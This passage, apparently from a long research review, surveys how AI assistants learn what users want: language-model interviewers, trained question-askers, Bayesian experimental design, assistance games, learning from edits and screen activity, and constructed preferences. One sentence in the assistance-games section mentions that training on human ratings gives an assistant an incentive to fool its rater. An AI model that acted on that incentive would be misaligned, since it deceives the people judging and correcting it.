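Participants also generally rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Those who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards, and on moral judgements the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An interviewer can help, since people don't notice what they have left out until something reminds them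 of it.

The study did not compare GATE with questions computed from a utility model. The closest alternative it tested chose varied articles without estimating how much any of them would improve the predictions. The experiments show that an interview by GPT-4 can beat a written description or a few minutes of labelling, but they don't settle whether it would beat the methods of Chajewska or Boutilier on a problem with known features. Nobody acted on the predictions either, and a model that can guess which of 16 articles someone would like is still far from being able to buy a non-refundable ticket safely.

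### Where a prompted interviewer goes wrong

Critics object that a model can't pick the most informative question without a reasonable estimate of its own uncertainty. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and prompted language models often aren't calibrated about users. In pilot tests, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions and found that it would give the same answer for a whole test set, so they switched to probabilities. Even then, the gains were smaller and less consistent on a second measure of how well the probabilities separated "yes" cases from "no" cases, particularly for open questions.

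*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem more directly by having models list possibilities that fitted the conversation so far. Before any questions were asked, the models concentrated heavily on a few possibilities, even with careful prompts and settings that made their output more random. GPT-4o also regularly proposed possibilities that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer. An assistant with this fault might rule out stops after the user's second answer, then suggest a layover in Madrid after the sixth.

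It is also unclear whether a language model's outputs reflect one consistent set of probabilities. A program can have the model generate a type of traveller and then predict that traveller's answer to a question, or predict an answer and then generate the type of traveller who gave it. Under ordinary probability theory, both orders should be equally likely to produce a thrifty traveller who accepts a stop. Choudhury and colleagues point out that with language models the two orders generally give different results, so a developer must decide which of the model's outputs to trust.

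Some failures are obvious from the transcripts. Li and colleagues repeated part of their study with Mixtral, a smaller open model, which performed about as well as GPT-4 overall. But one participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction in the first answer and then got more than ten questions about it, including whether such fiction might improve emergency shelters. When the participant eventually asked to talk about running instead, the next question was about articles on how running could help in "real-world emergency preparedness".

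A later model did not always do better. When Li and colleagues gave the GPT-4 transcripts to GPT-4o for prediction, open questions stayed ahead on articles but fell behind on emails, apparently because GPT-4o gave too much weight to careless answers. One participant answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a dot after the @ sign, but then accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4 had predicted and GPT-4o had not.

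### Training models to ask useful questions

Prompted models ask poor questions partly because their makers mostly trained them for other tasks. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite evidence that training on human ratings of replies makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and a question on its own may look less helpful than an answer. *STaR-GATE* instead judges questions by whether they lead to a better answer later.

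It uses three models. The questioner sees a task, such as recommending a book, but knows nothing about the user. The roleplayer answers the questions while pretending to be a person with a written life story. The oracle sees both the task and the life story and writes an ideal reply. The reward for a conversation is

reward = log P(ideal reply, given the task and the conversation)

where P is the probability that the original, untrained questioner would write that reply. Suppose the life story mentions a bad knee, and the ideal reply recommends an aisle seat on a direct flight. A conversation that uncovers the knee makes this reply more likely and earns a higher reward than one about airline meals. Nobody has to mark individual questions as good or bad.

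Andukuri and colleagues paired everyday tasks with invented people to get 25,500 combinations, and set aside 500 for testing. For each training pair, the questioner held ten conversations of up to three questions. They kept the conversation with the highest reward, trained the original model to ask those questions and then reply to the task, and repeated the process with the improved model. Training on the final reply was essential. When they trained on questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and just kept asking. When they trained on the oracle's ideal replies, it learned to mention personal details it had never elicited, so a travel assistant trained this way might plan a trip around a knee injury its user doesn't have.

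After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With other models playing the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write replies based on the trained model's conversations, those replies won at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after a third round. Better questions may therefore account for only a small part of the gain, most of which depended on learning to use the answers. The training also gave the model no practice in deciding when to stop, since the program chose the length of each conversation at random.

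STaR-GATE learns only from the best conversations, and Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, argue that it therefore never learns which questions to avoid. They keep the worst of the ten conversations as well, and train the model to make the whole sequence of questions from the best one more likely relative to the sequence from the worst. A separate comparison does the same for the final replies:

total loss = (loss on questions + λ × loss on replies) / (1 + λ)

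A larger λ makes the reply matter more. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, with GPT-4 as judge. They averaged GPT-4's scores over both orders of the replies to allow for its position bias. Comparing whole conversations still doesn't identify which question made the difference, so a pointless question in an otherwise good conversation gets rewarded too.

In October 2025, Google researchers Montazeralghaem, Boutilier (who developed many of the computed methods) and colleagues took a different approach in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They start with a complete profile and remove information from it. One profile lists favourite film genres, themes, humour and directors, along with a limited interest in animated musicals. A large model writes a question for each piece of information and orders the questions from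 general to specific. The program then deletes the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each deletion produces a training example. Given the profile without its directors, for instance, the model being trained should learn to ask about directors. By learning to reverse the deletions, it learns to start with an empty profile and fill it in, as image generators learn to turn random noise into a picture.

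The test allowed ten questions and compared the recovered profile with the original. Training raised two measures of word overlap between the profiles, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model also asked its questions in a sensible order, with genre and decade before directors, and special effects near the end. Keeping earlier questions in the profile alongside the answers helped it avoid repeating itself. The untrained model did worse when the earlier questions were kept, because its new questions revealed little.

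Scoring a model on how much of a profile it recovers has the same weakness as maximising information gain, because every recovered detail counts whether or not it affects a decision. It may also narrow what the model asks about. The simulated user expressed no preference on subjects its profile didn't cover, so the model had little to gain from asking about anything unusual. A travel assistant trained this way would probably become good at asking about budgets and departure times, but would ask about a cello only if cellos appeared in its training profiles.

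All three training studies used only simulated users, whose reliability is disputed. Li and colleagues found that their simulated participants ranked elicitation methods much as people did for articles and emails, but not for moral judgements. Simulated users also never get bored, and the life stories in STaR-GATE give them an answer to almost any question. Real users may say "it depends" or not answer at all.

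### Calculating information gain with a language model

BED-LLM leaves the model as it is and changes how the program uses it. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics behind information gain. Choudhury and colleagues let the language model supply the possibilities and the questions, but calculate which question to ask:

1. The model proposes a varied batch of possibilities, such as types of traveller. The program discards any that would make an earlier answer too unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable.
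2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each remaining possibility, the model estimates how probable each answer would be.
4. The program calculates the information gain of each question from these estimates, asks the best one and starts again with the user's answer.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller could still be a student on a tight budget, a consultant with a meeting, a parent with a toddler or a retired person in no hurry. The table shows how likely each is to say yes to three questions, with uncertainty in bits.

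| Question | Student | Consultant | Parent | Retired person | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the traveller were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept a stop to save €60? | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Do you want to arrive on the right day? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you prefer Airbus to Boeing? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

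The question about aircraft scores zero even though its answer is unpredictable. Choudhury and colleagues give a similar example from a guessing game about famous people, where asking whether the mystery person prefers thrash metal to death metal would be almost useless.

This procedure addresses both faults they found. The filter removes possibilities that contradict the conversation, and equal weights stop the model from putting nearly all its confidence in one guess. But equal weights also discard useful knowledge, such as that thrifty travellers are much more common than travelling cellists. The filter, like minimax regret, can also rule out the user's true preferences after one mistaken answer, unless its threshold is lenient.

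In 20 Questions, where the model must identify something by asking about it, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for questions. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the setups and lowered it in none. Choudhury and colleagues also report noticeable gains in film recommendation, even when the simulated user answering the questions behaved differently from what the questioning model would predict. Neither test involved real users. 20 Questions is also an unusually favourable test, because the answer is fixed before the game begins and most questions about it have a clear yes or no answer. A traveller, by contrast, may be unsure how much a direct flight is worth and may change their mind on seeing the price.

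The multiple-choice format removes some of the breadth that made a language model attractive. A user who can only pick "under 20 kg" or "over 20 kg" cannot mention the cello. *CA-BED*, a 2026 method, is designed to relax this restriction by allowing ambiguous or partial answers, and it plans over several turns instead of one.

Calculation also takes time, because BED-LLM must query the model about every combination of question and possibility before it can ask anything. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) move that work into training by rewarding a model for asking questions with high information gain, so that it can later ask them without the calculation. They report that this more than doubled a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate at 20 Questions. Training can therefore correct much of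 the weakness, at least in small models and in games with definite answers.

It is less clear how much the weakness matters in the largest models. In July 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still described poor information gathering over several turns as a common problem, and gpt-5.2 asked many questions in the study by Saracay and colleagues. The strongest models of autumn 2026 appeared after all these experiments and may well ask better questions without special training. A capable model could notice that it has asked about the same subject three times. It is harder to judge from a game of 20 Questions whether the model can tell that the next answer won't change the booking, because every bit of information helps in that game.

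BED-LLM doesn't check this either, because it chooses questions to maximise information gain. The underlying framework allows other goals, so a program could instead choose the question that most improves the expected booking. But it would then need a score for how good each flight is for each imagined traveller, which means putting numbers on stops, prices and departure times again. OPEN, a system by Handa and colleagues, combines a language model with an explicit model of this kind, but its questions are limited to comparisons over a fixed set of features.

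## The case for learning from behaviour instead of asking

Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight has usually booked flights before. Their old confirmation emails show what they paid, when they left and whether they accepted a stop, and the assistant can read them without taking any of the user's time. It can also learn from the user's calendar or from the changes they make to a draft itinerary. Supporters of learning from behaviour want an assistant to use this evidence first and ask only about preferences the evidence doesn't make clear.

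Behaviour may also show preferences that people can't put into words or don't think to mention. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick one with an extremely long layover, because nothing in the instructions rules it out. If the traveller has paid extra to avoid long layovers on earlier trips, the agent could infer that preference from the old bookings. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences" and those that people describe "stated preferences".

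### Inference from choices

An assistant can learn from past choices without asking the user anything, using the same formula that it uses to update its beliefs from answers. Suppose the user's records show that they twice chose a flight like B (€240, direct) over one like A (€180, with a stop and a dawn departure). With T at 20, those two bookings raise the probability that the user is comfort-minded from 50% to 96%.

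However, the assistant needs to know what the user turned down. A confirmation for a 6:30 flight shows little about whether the user likes early mornings if every flight that day left before seven. If an employer paid for a direct flight, the booking shows little about what the user would spend on one. Booking sites may record which flights they displayed, but confirmation emails don't.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to sequences of actions by searching for a reward function under which the whole sequence makes sense. For example, if a user opens six hotel pages and leaves each one as soon as the map loads, location probably matters more to them than the photographs.

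### Assistance games

An assistant that only watches has to decide when it has learned enough to start helping. In an assistance game, the assistant learns and helps at the same time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues defined these games in 2016, calling them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model two years earlier.

The user and the assistant are two players who share one reward function. The function depends on parameters, written θ, that describe what the user wants. The user knows θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both of them act, and the assistant tries to maximise

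expected total reward = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(situation, user's action, assistant's action; θ) ]

Here E is the average over everything the assistant is unsure of, including θ, and t counts the steps. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

Everything the user does is evidence about θ, so the assistant benefits from observing it. It can also ask a question when the answer is useful enough to justify asking. A travel assistant might start by comparing trains from the airport, which is useful whatever the user's budget, and put off the hotel search until it has seen which neighbourhoods the user looks at. The reward depends on what the user wants rather than on whether they approve of the assistant's work. This removes the incentive to fool the rater that exists in training on human ratings.

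Researchers had tried these games only on small problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) then built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. It is set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. The user and the assistant build a house together, but only the user sees the blueprint. Each correct block that either of them places earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

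A standard training method failed at this task because most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block the user wants in each position and what the user will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

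Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Assistants that learned by imitating people, as most language models do at first, saved only four or five actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. Participants rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. Once, when it had built the walls too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

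Mistakes in Minecraft are easy to fix because anyone can break a misplaced block, but buying a non-refundable ticket is hard to undo. The players could also see a complete blueprint, and few travellers have one for a trip.

The results depended heavily on how the assistant expected people to behave. Assistants did worst when they had trained with simulated people who chose nearly the best action every time. After five minutes, these simulated people had built 96% or 97% of a house, while real people had built 42%. The most useful assistants had trained with partners that imitated recorded players but also planned ahead a little.

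The theory also has gaps. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that existing methods perform well in experiments but lack a proof that they learn to play as well as possible. Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

### Learning from a user's edits

Present assistants can use simpler methods. When one drafts an itinerary or an email to a hotel, the user often changes the draft before using it, and the changes show what was wrong. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned this into a general method. Their program, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged:

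1. For each new task, it finds the most similar past tasks and retrieves the written preferences it stored with them.
2. The language model combines these into one description and follows it in a draft.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
4. If the edits are substantial, the model writes down the preference that best explains them. Otherwise it stores the description it has just used.

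Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort by counting the words, or pieces of words, that the user had to insert, delete or replace. GPT-4 played a user whose preferences varied with the type of document, such as bullet points in summaries of Wikipedia pages and emojis in summaries of research papers. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant given the true preferences reduced editing by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER missed much of the possible gain.

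The assistant had to match preferences to the type of task. One that inferred one preference from its first few drafts and applied it everywhere caused 35% more editing of summaries than one that learned nothing. A travel assistant could make the same mistake if it saw a user delete dawn flights from a business trip and then left them out when planning a cheap family holiday.

Few people took part in the tests. Seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best alternative in 73% of comparisons. Three others edited CIPHER's drafts, but they followed preferences that Gao and colleagues had given them. The tests therefore show that CIPHER can recover a written preference, which may be tidier than a real person's taste.

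Later work has applied the idea to plans as well as text. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a language model briefly summarises each change, noting, for example, that the user removed two people from an outreach plan but kept others who were faculty members. For emails, the program learns only from edits to style and format, because correcting a date is not evidence of the user's taste. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several ways of training a model on edits and finds that none is always best, although a simple combination of them worked best in two domains.

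In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tested whether models could predict the changes that real users had requested in logged conversations, and found that some were inherently hard to predict. Kikuta therefore trained a second model to hide suggestions that were probably wrong. With this filter, the share of cases in which at least one of five displayed suggestions was right rose by 12 to 25 percentage points.

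An untouched draft is also ambiguous. CIPHER treats it as confirmation that the stored preference was right, but a tired user who approves every draft without reading it produces the same record. The assistant would then store its own guess as the user's preference and reuse it.

### Building a user model from the whole computer

A user's edits cover only what the assistant has drafted. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from anything on the user's screen. It writes a list of propositions about the user in plain English, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the assistant gives "User is invited to friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0. It gives "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" only 0.4, because that is a guess.

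A language model writes the propositions and records the evidence for each. It also estimates how soon each will go out of date, since "is debugging a memory leak" expires sooner than "is a Ph.D. student". When new evidence arrives, the program finds related propositions and rewrites them or changes the confidence assigned to them. The user can read, edit and delete everything on the list.

In the first test, 18 people let the program read 200 of their emails and then judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76% as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Simpler versions of the program were nearly as accurate, at 73% and 74%, because true statements about someone's inbox are easy to produce. The full version had better confidence scores, and participants usually preferred its propositions.

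Five people then let the program watch their screens for five days, and judged 79% of its propositions correct. Shaikh and colleagues measured the confidence scores by their average squared distance from the truth, where lower is better and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The program scored 0.17 on email but 0.28 on screen activity, where its confidence was no more accurate than a constant 50%. It mostly erred by being too cautious, which is safer than overconfidence for an assistant that spends money.

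An experimental assistant called Gumbo used these propositions to offer help without being asked. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant enjoyed planning his own trips. The model had recorded this, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for his honeymoon and left the schedule to him. In about a fifth of cases, Gumbo's idea was reasonable but it failed to carry it out.

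Watching users takes none of their time, but it can reveal far more about them than a questionnaire. Answering a question about flexible dates may hint at a job interview, while a screenshot can include the invitation. Shaikh and colleagues therefore used open models on servers that only their team could access, and stored the email study's propositions on participants' own computers. They also turned off connections to outside search and code tools by default. They eventually want the whole system to run on the user's machine.

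The program also audits each observation before recording anything. It checks what kind of information the observation contains, whom it concerns and whether the user would normally share it in that setting. If a professor discusses course materials with colleagues but never shares passwords, the program should record the discussion but not a banking login.

The audit worked most of the time. In the email study, participants objected on privacy grounds to 7 of the 180 propositions from the full version. One was surprised that the program named some of their friends, who presumably hadn't agreed to be included. In the screen study, the audit wrongly treated sensitive topics as acceptable to record if the participant had discussed them with other people. All five participants in that study knew the researchers directly or through someone else, and one said, "If I didn't know you and trust you,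 I would never install this thing."

### Choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested whether choices communicate more than instructions. Of the 296 adults in the United States who finished the study, they excluded 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and 6 whose instructions contained nothing useful, leaving 267. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum or a gamble for a larger one. While still able to see those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Part of their pay could depend on what the agents chose, so they had a reason to write carefully.

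Ellis and Huang gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent only the person's first 13 choices and another only the instructions. They then counted how often each agent correctly predicted the person's new choices.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

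The gap of three percentage points between choices and the person's own instructions is small but statistically significant. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Two choices from easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

Claude's instructions worked about as well as the choices, so written language itself was not the obstacle. Its instructions were also much longer than people's, averaging 1,546 characters against 239, and referred more to "expected value", where people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. This suggests a compromise in which the assistant observes a few choices and writes the description for the user to check.

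Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people whose decisions departed most from standard theory. For example, many people prefer a certain €30 to an 80% chance of €40, but also prefer a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would pick the same amount both times. The first 13 choices gave each person four opportunities to show a reversal of this general kind. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices. People with no reversals could expect about the same accuracy from either agent. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences like these involve more considerations, which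 people can act on without being able to list them.

People were poor judges of which source worked better for them. When they had to pick one agent to decide on their behalf, 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two.

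Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, though the two models otherwise produced similar results. Ellis and Huang link this gap to differences in how the two companies train their models, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. A developer who supplies both a booking history and a written profile can't assume that every model will resolve conflicts between them the same way.

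The experiment supports learning from choices more than it supports silent observation. People made the 13 choices because the researchers asked them to, so each one was a query that took effort to answer. The instructions were also a single piece of writing, whereas a language model interviewer could have asked about whatever was missing. And the lotteries had only prizes and probabilities, so there was no equivalent of a cello that only a written note could have mentioned.

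### The same behaviour can fit different preferences

The agents in that experiment scored a point for predicting a choice even if the person would later have called it a mistake. An assistant acting for a user has to distinguish what the user wants from the user's mistakes, and choices alone may not be enough to do this.

Suppose a booking site's list order affects what people buy, and being at the top is worth €70 to a flight in the mind of one thrifty traveller. This traveller's utility for B is 30 lower than for A, but when B is at the top, they choose as if it were 40 higher. With T at 20, the formula gives:

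| Traveller | Chooses B when B is at the top | Chooses B when A is at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort-minded, ignores the order | 88% | 88% |
| Thrifty, drawn to the top of the list | 88% | 1% |

If the site always lists direct flights first, these two travellers leave identical records however often they fly. An assistant that searches the airlines' databases directly doesn't use the site's list, but it would still buy B for both of them, giving the thrifty traveller a regret of 30 per trip.

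Changing the order would reveal the difference, but only because the assistant assumes that nobody cares about a flight's position on the page for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. Any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them, including absurd ones. In the choice formula, a utility difference of 40 with a T of 20 gives the same probabilities as a difference of −40 with a T of −20. The second pair would describe someone who wants flight A and reliably picks the other flight. More data can't rule this person out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

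Defenders of learning from behaviour can reply that the necessary assumptions are often uncontroversial. People generally prefer to pay less for the same flight, and they aren't trying to fail. An assistant that assumes this can rule out the perverse traveller and learn a lot from ordinary bookings.

Researchers can also measure how people err. Laidlaw and colleagues' most realistic simulated players drew on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. But the researchers had assigned the blueprints, so they knew what each person was trying to build and could recognise a misplaced block. A developer who studies travel bookings doesn't know what each traveller wanted, and has to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same records.

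A related problem is that people don't always endorse their own habits. A user may always book the cheapest dawn flight and regret it each time the alarm rings. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of someone could help that person indulge, for example by cancelling meetings to make more time for ice cream. Their program also wrongly treated a phishing email as a sign of a participant's own interest, with fairly high confidence.

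Several later systems try to prevent such errors by instructing the language model. The prompt in *Deep Personalization* (2026) tells the model not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) warns the model that the content on a screen may not reflect what the user is doing or believes. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) instructs it to infer what people think and feel from what they do. These instructions may make a model more careful, but to know whether this user is happy with the dawn flights, it needs other evidence, such as a complaint in a message to a friend or the user's answer when it shows them the inference.

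Behaviour also can't reveal a preference that the user has never had a chance to act on. Someone who has always flown alone has no record of how they would travel with a baby, and someone who could never afford a direct flight may look as if they like stops. Observation also misses what happens elsewhere. One participant in the screen study regretted that the program couldn't see what he was doing on his phone.

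A language model can fill some of these gaps by reasoning from related evidence, as Shaikh and colleagues' program did when it guessed that a wedding guest would need a suit. It might find a concert in Lisbon in the user's calendar and a receipt for cello strings, and infer that the user will need to transport a cello. But if the user has never flown with the cello, the records don't show whether they would put it in the hold or pay for a second seat. An assistance game allows the assistant to ask, and it probably should when a second fare is at stake.

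## The case that preferences are formed during the conversation

A traveller who has never flown with a cello may have no view on whether it should go in the hold. If an assistant asks, the traveller can only guess. But they might form a preference within a minute if somebody explained how airlines handle instruments and what a second seat would cost.

Psychologists call this a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms while making the decision. The approaches described so far mostly assume that the user already wants something definite, which the assistant must discover from answers or behaviour. If that is often false, an assistant that only asks questions will collect answers users made up on the spot, and may buy non-refundable tickets based on them. People who think preferences are constructed want the assistant to give users the knowledge they need to form one.

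### When the answer depends on the question

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered players two gambles, with chips worth 25 cents each.

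| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players first chose between a safe gamble and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Their choices split about evenly, but about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe gamble.

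The standard formula for noisy answers can't explain this. Random mistakes would produce about as many reversals in each direction, but at most around one in ten of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safe gamble. According to Slovic, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it for the risk, usually by too little. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to compare with a cash price.

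Such inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a player values the long shot at 14 chips and the safe gamble at 9, but picks the safe gamble when choosing between them. An experimenter could sell this player the long shot for 14 chips, swap it for the safe gamble, and buy that back for 9, leaving the player 5 chips poorer without having played either gamble.

Economists were sceptical, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They designed their experiments to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually made them disappear, but only in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People get some of that repetition and feedback when they fly to Lisbon every month, but not when they plan a honeymoon.

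Slovic also reports the effect outside gambling, in a study of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme.

A travel assistant could run into the same problem. A user might choose flight B (€240, direct) over flight A (€180, with a stop and a dawn departure) because comfort matters most to them. But if asked what price would make B as good as A, the same user might say €210, which implies that A is better when B costs €240. The assistant would book B if it had asked the user to choose a flight, and A if it had asked for a price. Neither answer is obviously what the user really wants.

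Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people have too little mental capacity to hold a well-defined preference about everything, so they construct preferences using whatever strategy suits the task. For example, they might look only at the most important feature or ignore small differences. Baruch Fischhoff made a similar argument in 1991. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people work out specific preferences from more basic values. A parent may know that money is short and that the children must sleep, but not have worked out what this means for a layover in Madrid.

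The claim has limits. Slovic applies it to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. A frequent flyer who always wants an aisle seat presumably has a settled preference. Even in medicine, people's answers can be fairly steady. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial in which some seriously ill hospital patients were encouraged to deliberate and others had to answer intuitively. The two groups expressed similar preferences in four scenarios. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* likewise found little evidence that reflection changed people's preferences about states of health, although a minority's preferences may develop during elicitation. These findings suggest that thinking for longer often doesn't change people's preferences. They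 are weaker evidence about users who lack an important fact, such as what a fare rule means, because reflection can't supply it.

Researchers who hold the constructive view can still use explicit utility models. Slovic and two colleagues argued in 1993 that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended multiattribute utility theory because it takes people through their values systematically, so that people can defend the resulting preference. The same theory is the basis of the computed questions that Boutilier and others developed.

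### Reacting to concrete options

Software developers applied this idea long before language models. In example critiquing, the system shows several options as soon as the user has stated a wish or two. It records each critique as a new preference, searches again and shows other options. The Automated Travel Assistant, which Greg Linden and colleagues described in 1997, planned flights this way.

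The preferences a user forms depend heavily on which examples the system shows. If it always picks the closest matches to the stated wishes, a user who asked for a cheap flight may see three dawn departures with a stop in Madrid, and nothing in that list will prompt them to consider leaving later. A better list also includes an option that would be best if the user cared about something they haven't mentioned. Flight B is a poor match for "cheap", but a user who sees it may realise that they would pay €60 to sleep longer and skip Madrid.

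Computed shortlists also contain varied options, but the assistant chooses them to distinguish between preferences already in its model. A user's critique of an option can introduce a new preference, although older systems could use it only if it matched a field in their database.

Examples are less useful when they don't show the important difference. Some cheap itineraries consist of two separate tickets, and a traveller who misses the second flight because the first was late may have to buy a new ticket. On the screen, such an itinerary can look just like an ordinary connection, so the user needs an explanation before they can decide whether to take the risk.

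### A model of users who learn

In June 2026, Saracay and colleagues combined questions, examples and explanations in a formal model called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". It starts with F, the set of all features that might matter to a user. Within F is a smaller set, S, which contains the features on which the user has formed a preference so far. At the start of the conversation S may contain only two or three features. After each of the assistant's messages it changes as follows:

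new S = old S + any features that the message raised in a suitable way

What counts as suitable depends on the feature. Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from economics, which the table illustrates with the trip to Lisbon.

| Category | Lisbon example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search feature | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience feature | The atmosphere of a hotel | An example |
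| Credence feature | Who pays after a missed connection | An explanation |

Other researchers usually give simulated users a full set of preferences from the start, which treats every feature as a search feature. An assistant does well with such users by asking as many questions as it can. But with a CoPref user, asking about an experience or credence feature achieves nothing.

Saracay and colleagues checked these categories with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person got a direct question about each of ten features, such as price, material and neckline. They could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody managed all ten without help, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations at some point. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75% of the time after an explanation.

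The categories also varied between people, and only gender fell into the same category for everyone. So an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of features that need explaining, and has to notice which ones puzzle the user it is helping.

The study was small, its participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth, and none of them actually bought a sweater. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, whether or not the person would have stuck to it. The study also had no comparison group in which people who said they weren't sure were simply asked the same question again. Some of them might have come up with an answer anyway, as people do in experiments on preference reversal.

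### Testing assistants on users who learn

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models recommend clothes, films or books to simulated CoPref users. Each domain has 100 users, and each user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The model talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of at least 26,000 items and recommends five. The user then picks one, judging only by the features in S. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target, so a model can recommend the target and still fail because the user doesn't recognise it.

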